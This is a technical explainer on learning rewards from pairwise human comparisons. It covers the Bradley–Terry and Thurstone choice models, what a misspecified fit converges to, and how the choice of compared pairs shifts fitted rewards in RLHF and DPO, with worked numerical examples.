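# Learning rewards from human comparisons when the model of human choice is wrong

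## How are rewards learned from human comparisons?

In reward learning from human comparisons, people choose between two samples of behaviour, and an algorithm uses many such choices to infer a numerical score for behaviour in general. An AI system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. This technique is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have also used RLHF for their language models.

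Inferring scores from choices requires a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how likely a person is to pick one option over another, given how much they value each. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for chess tournaments and taste tests. People do not choose exactly as the model predicts, so the inferred scores can differ from how much they value the options, and a system that maximises those scores can behave in ways that reflect the error.

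In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot, repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, usually with some randomness, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. Writing a reward function is much harder for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). One alternative is to infer the reward from demonstrations, but this requires somebody who can perform the task well. Comparisons require less skill, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), because a person can judge behaviour without being able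 to produce it.

### Clips and responses

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks. They asked contractors to compare segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behaviour, shown as video clips of one to two seconds. Contractors marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as incomparable. The researchers dropped incomparable pairs and counted a tie as half a preference for each clip. They trained a neural network to assign a reward to each step so that the sum of rewards within each clip (its partial return) explained the choices. The agent kept training on the current reward estimate and supplied new clips. Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

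With language models, people compare responses to the same prompt. Lambert describes a prompt and its response as a complete episode, in which the whole response counts as one action and earns one reward. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), the usual way to collect the data is to generate a few responses per prompt and have people label either one pair or all pairs. The statistics are the same as in 2017, except that rewards are no longer summed over steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for reward models.

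### From scores to choices

People who compare the same two items more than once do not always give the same answer. To explain this, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that each item, such as a weight or a handwriting sample, has a typical value on a mental scale. In his model, the impression an item makes varies around that value from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses the item that makes the stronger impression at the time. Economists call models of this kind random utility models.

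Let $r_i$ be the score of option $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise in the impression it makes. A person picks $i$ over $j$ when $r_i+\varepsilon_i > r_j+\varepsilon_j$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_i < r_i-r_j$. The probability of this is

$$P(i \succ j) = F(r_i - r_j),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference in noise. $F$ is the link function: an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. Its shape depends on the noise. If each $\varepsilon$ independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, then $F$ is the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

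$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i-r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_j-r_i}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being picked. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 percent chance. The difference in reward equals the log-odds of picking $i$ over $j$, $r_i - r_j = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of picking $i$.

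Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect about two dozen derivations of this formula, several of which do not involve noise. One derivation assumes that odds always multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, then they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model follows from this assumption, which is a strong one about human choices but useful because data can contradict it. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

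Thurstone used normally distributed noise. In the simplest version, with independent noise of variance 1 for every option, the link function is $\Phi\big((r_i-r_j)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The choice between this model and the Bradley–Terry model hardly matters on ordinary data, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports very similar results from both. The models differ more when one option is strongly favored. If both give the better option a 75 percent chance at some difference in score, then at five times that difference the worse option wins once in 244 comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, but only about once in 2,700 under Thurstone's.

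The scale of the noise is called its temperature. With temperature $\tau$, the Bradley–Terry probability becomes $\sigma((r_i-r_j)/\tau)$, which approaches $1/2$ as $\tau$ rises.

### Fitting the scores

The standard fit picks the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it in these terms, as maximum likelihood under a random utility model. For language models, write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the response the annotator preferred, $y^-$ for the other one, and $r_\theta$ for a reward model with parameters $\theta$. Training minimises the average of the negative log-likelihood over the data:

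$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss. The contribution falls to 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

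With only a few options, one can fit a separate score to each. Bradley analyzes 372 judgments from a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 percent, and the fitted scores imply 83 percent. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2, so the fitted scores still imply a 62 percent chance that a taster would prefer version 3 to version 4. The model passed a standard test of fit on the five pairs that tasters did compare. Bradley found such a fit typical of food and consumer testing. Where the model failed, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

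Comparisons determine only differences in score. Add 10 to every score and all the choice probabilities stay as they were. For language models the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, since annotators never compare responses to different prompts. The unit is arbitrary too: doubling all the scores and the temperature changes nothing, so analysts usually set the temperature to 1 and thereby measure reward in units of noise. (There is also a limit to what a finite set of comparisons can determine. If some options win every comparison against the rest, the likelihood keeps rising as their scores grow, and no finite best fit exists.)

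A small example shows the calculation in both directions. Let three responses A, B and C have scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in score | Chance that the first wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.65 |
| B against C | 1.0 | 73.1% | 2.72 |
| A against C | 1.5 | 81.8% | 4.48 |

An analyst who knows only the percentages can take the log-odds, set C's score to 0, and recover scores of 1 for B and 1.5 for A. Comparing A with C directly gives the same result as going through B, because the odds multiply (1.65 × 2.72 ≈ 4.48). Suppose instead that people pick A over C only 60 percent of the time, and the other two percentages stay the same. The direct comparison then puts A ahead of C by 0.41, while the route through B still puts it ahead by 1.5. No three scores reproduce all three percentages. The Bradley–Terry model is then misspecified, meaning that no setting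 of its parameters correctly describes the choices of the people who gave the data. Fitting the model still returns three scores, which look no different from those of a correct model.

### From the fit to a policy

In the original form of RLHF, developers train a separate reward model and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

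The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves some variety in them.

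This objective has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the whole expression, up to a constant, into $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the policy

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies coincide, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal chances and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy produces them 55, 33 and 12 percent of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises A's share to 71 percent.

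Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this solution to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two responses. What remains, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, is the implicit reward of a policy $\pi_\theta$. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly:

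$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

In the example with $\beta$ at 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.49, −0.01 and −1.01, which are the original scores minus a constant. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same choices and the same optimal policy.

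DPO is simpler and needs less computing power, and developers have used it for models such as Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. However, developers can test a separate reward model on its own. Both methods fit a Bradley–Terry likelihood, so they start with the same, possibly wrong, model of human choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when annotators disagree, replacing the explicit reward with an implicit one does not determine whose preferences count.

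### Three assumptions

Interpreting a fitted reward as a measure of what people want requires assumptions about what people score, how scores and noise together produce choices, and whether each option has a single score.

People may judge by different criteria from those the developer had in mind. Christiano and colleagues modelled a contractor as judging a clip by its partial return, the sum of its rewards regardless of when they came, but later experiments suggest that people often judge clips by something else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions that an annotator may also reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Such choices could fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the fitted score would then accurately measure how convincing a response sounds.

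To account for noise in human choices, the model assumes a logistic link function and the same temperature for every pair. Thurstone expected ambiguous specimens to produce larger fluctuations, and the general form of his law gives each specimen its own amount of noise. Christiano and colleagues argued that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward. They therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the contractor answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent.

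A single score that fits all the comparisons may not exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Annotators can differ in their preferences, or choices can run in a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. No link function can make a score fit a cycle, since A would have to score higher than itself. Some training objectives avoid the problem by not using a score.

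It is not always obvious which assumption has failed. In the example where people pick A over C only 60 percent of the time, a different link function would not explain this. A's lead over C is larger than B's, and people pick B over C 73 percent of the time, so any increasing link function would predict at least 73 percent for A over C. Either the noise differs from pair to pair or the three responses have no common scale.

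### Four measures of harm

How much a failed assumption matters depends on what one measures. The fitted model's choice probabilities are the easiest to check, because developers can hold back some comparisons and see how well the model predicts them. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing reward models this way for accuracy and calibration (whether choices predicted at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time), and also checking the behaviour that results from training with them.

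A reward model can predict choices correctly and still get reward differences wrong. If the true difference between two responses is 3, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but answer at random a tenth of the time, they pick the better response in 90.7 percent of comparisons. A plain Bradley–Terry fit to this pair reproduces that percentage exactly but estimates the difference as 2.28. If the true difference is 6, the estimate is 2.90. The fit gets the order right, but it shrinks large differences far more than small ones.

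With more than two options, a misspecified fit has to compromise between pairs, which can reverse the ranking implied by the average log-odds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in two groups, a and b against c and d. Annotators prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, but lean towards c or d in the other three comparisons between the groups. The preference for b over d is strong enough that the average log-odds favour a and b. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores nonetheless give a and b an average reward 0.066 lower than that of c and d.

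A coarser measure is whether the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the true reward. The ranking can be correct even when the differences between scores are far off. But a correct ranking of options doesn't determine which policy is better, because a policy can choose among several options at random, and its average reward then depends on the differences between their scores. Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 1.5, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives B has an average reward of 1, and a policy that gives A or C with equal chance has an average of 0.75. If a biased fit lowers B's score to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the three responses keep their order, but the policy that always gives B now scores below the other policy.

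Developers ultimately care about how much true reward the trained policy earns. This is also the hardest measure to check, because the true reward is known only in simulations. Some errors in the learned reward are harmless by this measure. If the policy already avoids a bad response, scoring that response far too low barely changes how much true reward the policy earns.

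## What does a Bradley–Terry fit recover when the model is wrong?

As the number of comparisons grows, the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit converge to a limit, called the population fit, whether or not the model is correct. If the model is correct, the population fit equals the true reward up to an added constant. Otherwise, no single set of scores can match all the choice probabilities, and the population fit is a compromise between them that depends on the loss function.

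### The closest model

Maximum likelihood maximises the average log-probability of the data. With unlimited data, this average becomes an expectation over the true distribution $g$. Lecture notes from Stanford, *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), split the expectation for a model $f_\theta$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(X)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, f_\theta).$$

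The first term does not depend on $\theta$, so the best parameters minimise the KL divergence from the truth to the model. If the model family contains the truth, the divergence can reach zero and the fit recovers the truth. Otherwise the fit converges to the closest member of the family, called the KL projection. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Halbert White, *Econometrica*, 1982) gave a general treatment, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber.

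A projection can match some features of the data exactly and get others badly wrong. For example, the exponential distribution has a single parameter, and maximum likelihood sets it so that the model's mean equals the average of the data. This happens even if the data are not exponential, but then the model's spread or its probability of extreme values may be far off.

More data brings the fit closer to the projection but doesn't reduce the projection's distance from the truth. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that a Bayesian Bradley–Terry fit also concentrates on the projection, the closest model in KL divergence, when rewards are weighted averages of several components.

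### What comparison data contain

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, apply this reasoning to preference data without assuming that any true scores exist. They start from the distribution $P(x, y^+, y^-)$ of the records themselves, each of which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For a given prompt $x$, let $P_{\text{win}}$ be the probability of a record in which $y$ beats $y'$, and $P_{\text{lose}}$ the probability of the reverse. The records then determine a preference distribution, the probability that $y$ wins given that the pair is $y$ and $y'$:

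$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{win}}}{P_{\text{win}} + P_{\text{lose}}}.$$

If $y$ beats $y'$ in 30 records and loses to it in 10, the estimate of $\omega$ is 75 percent.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent a preference distribution exactly when the odds factorise. There must be a positive function $h$ such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{P_{\text{win}}}{P_{\text{lose}}} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}.$$

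The score is then $\log h$. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an equivalent test for a finite set of options. The log-odds must add up to zero around any closed loop of compared pairs, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. People's preferences can fail this test even without a cycle, because their margins can be inconsistent.

The factorisation holds automatically if winners and losers are independent. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one from a separate distribution $p_-$, with neither draw affecting the other. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, with the score

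$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

For example, suppose one response makes up 6 percent of winners and 2 percent of losers, and another makes up 3 percent of each. Their scores are $\log 3$ and 0. A record in which the first beats the second has probability 0.06 × 0.03, which is three times the probability of the reverse, 0.03 × 0.02, as the scores imply.

Developers can create this independence by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The model is then correct, but the score measures how much more typical a response is of the good generator than of the bad one. If the good generator uses more bullet points, bullet points will raise the score whether or not anybody wants them.

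Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between the preferred and rejected responses as a warning sign, for instance when someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one. The sign is not conclusive, because the Bradley–Terry model can hold without independence. When annotators follow the model exactly and judge random pairs, a mediocre response wins mostly against poor ones, so winner and loser are dependent. The theorem's converse guarantees only that, for any preference distribution that fits the model, the same preference distribution can arise from independent winners and losers.

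For preference distributions that do not factorise, Pukdee and colleagues rewrite the Bradley–Terry loss as a sum over pairs. Leaving aside records that pair a response with itself, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = C + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim \tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

Here $C$ does not depend on the reward model, and the divergence is between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the true probability and one with the predicted probability. The average is over the comparison distribution $\tilde P$, which is how often annotators see each pair, regardless of how they answer. Pairs that annotators see more often therefore get more weight, and pairs they never see have no effect.

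The divergence penalises overconfidence heavily. If people pick a response 90 percent of the time, predicting 80 percent gives a divergence of 0.037, while predicting 99.9 percent gives 0.37. A misspecified fit therefore tends to be less accurate on some pairs in order to avoid near-certain predictions that are sometimes wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result in a simulation with 16 items and a small neural network. They generated choices from a Bradley–Terry model with a known reward, then altered the choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them but the closest scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square error of the learned reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the original probabilities and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered ones. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage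 points with the original probabilities but was still 6.6 points with the altered ones.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

When each option has its own score, the projection has a simple description. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that people pick $i$ over $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. If $a$ is the difference in score, the pair contributes

$$w_{ij}\big[-p_{ij}\log\sigma(a) - (1-p_{ij})\log(1-\sigma(a))\big]$$

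to the loss, and the derivative of this with respect to $a$ is $w_{ij}(\sigma(a)-p_{ij})$, the weighted gap between the predicted and the true probability. Raising $r_i$ raises every difference $r_i - r_j$ by the same amount. At the minimum, the gaps for option $i$ must therefore add up to zero:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that the model predicts $i$ will win, and the right side is the share that $i$ does win. The same equality holds for the counts in a finite dataset, provided the best-fitting scores are finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes this result for sports teams, where each team's expected number of wins over the games it played equals its actual number.

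The model's predicted win totals match the observed totals whether or not the model is correct, so they can't be used to test it. An analyst has to look at individual pairs, where the model may predict too many wins for an option against one opponent and too few against another. The fitted scores depend only on how many times each pair was compared and how many times each option won in total. Two datasets that agree on these counts therefore yield the same scores, even if the results of individual pairs differ widely. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1963 derivation showing that if win totals contain everything the data reveal about the options' strengths, the choice model must be Bradley–Terry.

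Suppose now that annotators compare every pair equally often. The weights cancel, and the condition becomes

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}.$$

Dividing the right side by the number of other options gives the Borda score of $i$, its average probability of being preferred to the others, as Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) define it in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. If $i$ has a higher fitted score than $k$, the model gives $i$ a better than even chance against $k$, and a better chance than $k$ against each of the other options. The left side is therefore larger for $i$ than for $k$, and so is the Borda score. Options with equal fitted scores have equal Borda scores. So the fitted ranking is the same as the Borda ranking, however people choose.

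Borda scores are named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar rule for elections in the eighteenth century. Statisticians knew of their connection to the Bradley–Terry model long before RLHF. Butler and Whelan describe as familiar the result that the model ranks teams by won-lost record when every team plays every other team the same number of times. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the corresponding result for learned rewards, following a 2024 theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

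### Three options compared equally often

Suppose people pick A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent. These preferences consistently rank A first, B second and C third, but their log-odds do not sum as Bradley–Terry requires. The log-odds for A over B and B over C sum to 0.4 + 2.2 = 2.6, while the log-odds for A over C are only 0.8.

If every pair is compared equally often, A's probabilities of winning add up to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, B's to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and C's to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A and B must therefore receive the same score. If we set C's score to 0 and call the shared score $s$, the condition for A is $\sigma(0)+\sigma(s)=1.3$, so $\sigma(s)=0.8$ and $s=\log 4\approx 1.39$.

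| Pair | People pick the first | The fit predicts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 50% | 0.020 |
| B against C | 90% | 80% | 0.037 |
| A against C | 70% | 80% | 0.028 |

Each prediction is off by 10 percentage points, and the errors cancel for every option. A wins more often than predicted against B and less often against C, while B wins less often than predicted against A and more often against C. Choosing scores that reproduce the 60 percent for A over B exactly would raise the average divergence over the three pairs from 0.028 to 0.037, even with the best score for C.

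The fit ties A and B because B beats C by a large margin. This pattern could arise if B and C were nearly identical answers but C contained an obvious mistake, while A differed from both in ways that are harder to judge. Without C, the fit would put A ahead of B by 0.41. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, adding or removing a third option would not change the difference between the first two.

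In a slightly different example by Xing, people pick A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent, and B over C 88 percent. The majority in each pair favors the option with the higher true reward, but the fit ranks B above A. Xing attributes the uneven margins to limited attention, since people may overlook a large difference in quality when it takes effort to see.

The tie between A and B also depends on measuring closeness by KL divergence. Frauen and colleagues instead define the scores by a least-squares fit to the log-odds, which puts B ahead of A by 0.18 on the three percentages in the table. Xing proves that the two kinds of fit nearly coincide when all choices are close to even and the least-squares fit weights pairs by how often they appear, but 90 percent is far from even.

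The misfit was much smaller on one large real dataset. Xing analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and gave each model one score. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. The log-odds failed to add up by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008), although the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, compared with 0.041 in the three-option example. A rough correction for sampling noise reduced the loss to about 0.0013 bits. The votes pool many prompts and voters, so these figures describe the models' average performance and could hide larger inconsistencies between individual responses.

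### When the reward is a neural network

A neural network doesn't give each response its own freely adjustable score. Changing one of its parameters changes the scores of many responses at once, so training cannot match wins response by response. A weaker condition takes its place. The last layer of a typical reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the rest of the network calculates from the text. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

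$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\Big[\big(\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))-\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\,\big(\phi_k(x,y)-\phi_k(x,y')\big)\Big]=0$$

for every feature $\phi_k$. In other words, the average value of each feature among predicted winners equals its average among actual winners. If a feature measured length, for example, the model would get the average length of winning responses right. It could still overrate some long responses and underrate others. The fitted ranking need not be the Borda ranking, even with equal comparisons, because two responses with the same features receive the same score no matter how often each wins.

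The condition also assumes that training reaches a minimum of the loss, without a penalty on large weights. In practice, a response often appears in only one comparison. If every response does, widening the gap between the winners' scores and the losers' scores always lowers the loss, so no finite best fit exists. A network flexible enough to score every response separately would keep widening that gap. The final scores then depend on how the network links similar responses and on when training stops, and the projection result covers neither.

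Annotators never compare most pairs of responses. Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the network can represent the true reward, the guarantee by Pukdee and colleagues covers only pairs that the comparison distribution can produce. When each option has its own score, a chain of comparisons can sometimes link two options that were never compared directly, as in Bradley's taste test. If the data do not link two options, Butler and Whelan call the probability that one is preferred to the other "arbitrary", because every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. A network will still predict a value for such a pair, based on features that the two responses share with others. When the model is misspecified, the projection minimises error only on the pairs in the data, and its errors on other pairs can be much larger.

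To measure this risk, Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity called connectivity. For any two reward functions the network could represent, they divide the functions' disagreement on the compared pairs by their disagreement on the responses used for testing. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can look almost the same in the training data and still differ greatly on the test responses.

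The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, one of the four. They trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model. They recorded the margin, the typical size of the learned score differences, because estimation errors are less likely to reverse larger differences.

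| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which focus on safety, gave the least accurate models. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity, so connectivity does not correctly rank even these four datasets by model accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with another reward model, which supplied the test labels.

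## How does the result depend on which pairs are compared?

The Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to pairs that annotators see more often, so a misspecified model can learn different rewards from the same annotators' preferences if developers show them different pairs.

In the earlier example with inconsistent margins, people pick A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent. If annotators see all pairs equally often, A and B tie. If they almost never see A next to B, the scores only have to match the other two pairs, which they can do exactly. B's lead over C is then the log-odds of 90 percent, or 2.20, and A's lead over C is the log-odds of 70 percent, or 0.85, so B scores 1.35 above A. If annotators almost never see A next to C, A scores 0.41 above B, which is the log-odds of 60 percent.

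| Pairs that annotators see | A's score minus B's | B's score minus C's |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0 | 1.39 |
| Almost no A–B pairs | −1.35 | 2.20 |
| Almost no A–C pairs | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Almost no B–C pairs | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Most people prefer A to B in every row, yet without A–B pairs the fitted scores give A only a 21 percent chance of being chosen over B. The error is also hard to notice, because when one pair is almost absent, the scores reproduce choices on the other two exactly. A test on held-out comparisons from the same source would therefore show almost no error.

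### The theorem

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting scores depend on how pairs are sampled whenever preferences do not exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model. In its setting, both responses in a pair are drawn independently from a policy $\pi$, a random person chooses between them, and the data are unlimited. If the best-fitting scores under $\pi$ give the wrong probability for some pair, then some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions has different best-fitting scores.

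The proof uses the fact that predicted wins equal observed wins. With independent draws, every response faces opponents from $\pi$, so the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,p(y \succ y')$$

for each response $y$, where $p(y\succ y')$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. In words, the model is right about how often $y$ beats a random draw from $\pi$. Suppose it is wrong about how often $y$ beats one particular response, $z$. Construct a new policy that halves the probability of every response except $z$ and makes $z$ more common. The win rate of $y$ against the new policy is half its old win rate plus a multiple of its probability of beating $z$. The model agrees with the truth on the first part and disagrees on the second. The old scores therefore violate the condition under the new policy, and cannot be its best fit.

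In the example with equal shares of A, B and C, A beats a random draw 60 percent of the time (counting a draw of A itself as half a win), and the fitted scores predict the same rate. If B's share rises to two thirds and the others fall to a sixth each, A's true win rate is still 60 percent, but the scores fitted with equal shares predict 55 percent.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO, which fits the same likelihood, gives the same fit for every sampling distribution if and only if preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry. If nearly all sampled responses are one of two, the fit has to match people's choices between those two. Scores that are best for every sampling distribution must therefore match people's choices on every pair, which is possible only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

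Under Munos and colleagues' condition of independent draws, the population fit ranks responses by their probability of beating a random draw from $\pi$. The Borda ranking is the special case in which all responses are equally common. In the example, let $c$ be the share of draws that are C. A's probability of beating a random draw, minus B's, is $0.1 - 0.3c$, so A ranks first if C makes up less than a third of the draws, and B ranks first if it makes up more. When C makes up 10 percent and A and B split the rest equally, A's fitted reward is 0.29 higher than B's. When C makes up 80 percent, B's is 0.81 higher, because B beats C more often than A does.

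This rule can fail if someone picks pairs directly instead of drawing responses independently. Suppose annotators see A–B and B–C pairs equally often and almost no A–C pairs. If B wins 65 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent, A still gets the higher score, because the fit adjusts for A having been compared almost entirely with B.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence in language models that predict the outcome of an action. When such a model trains on a judge's choices between possible outcomes, the probabilities that minimise the loss depend not only on how often each outcome really happens, but also on the judge and on how often each outcome appears as a candidate.

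### When the ranking stays the same

The order of the fitted scores may stay the same even if the scores change with the sampling distribution. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that, for any three, people pick the highest over the lowest at least as often as they pick the highest over the middle one, and at least as often as they pick the middle one over the lowest. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model are strongly transitive. The preferences in the example are not, since people pick A over C less often than B over C.

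Chen and colleagues prove that identity preference optimization (IPO) preserves the order of strongly transitive preferences under any sampling distribution. IPO is related to DPO but uses win probabilities where DPO uses log-odds. With a uniform reference policy, IPO ranks responses by their probability of beating a random draw. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks them the same way, so the result also holds for Bradley–Terry scores.

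The guarantee requires independent draws. Suppose strongly transitive preferences rank four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and people pick A over C 60 percent of the time, C over D 51 percent, and B over D 90 percent. If annotators see only these three pairs, the fitted reward for B is 1.75 higher than for A, which reverses their order in the ranking.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose annotators make a million comparisons of the original three options, with 10,000 (one percent) between A and B and the rest split evenly between the other two pairs. Those 10,000 comparisons are enough to estimate A's 60 percent win rate against B to within about one percentage point. The fit still puts B 1.23 above A and gives A a 23 percent chance of beating B.

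The scores depend on which pairs are compared because the model is misspecified. Sampling error doesn't explain this, since another million comparisons in the same proportions would barely change the scores, and neither does poor coverage, since every pair has plenty of data. Comparing the missing pairs fixes poor coverage if the model is correct. If the model is misspecified, adding pairs only changes how the fit trades off errors across them, and the result still depends on how many pairs of each kind annotators see.

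The least-squares scores of Frauen and colleagues give every pair equal weight, so they define a target that does not depend on how often annotators see each pair. Computing them requires a separate estimate of the choice probability for every pair. The choice of equal weights still affects the ranking.

### Older policies, selected pairs and filters

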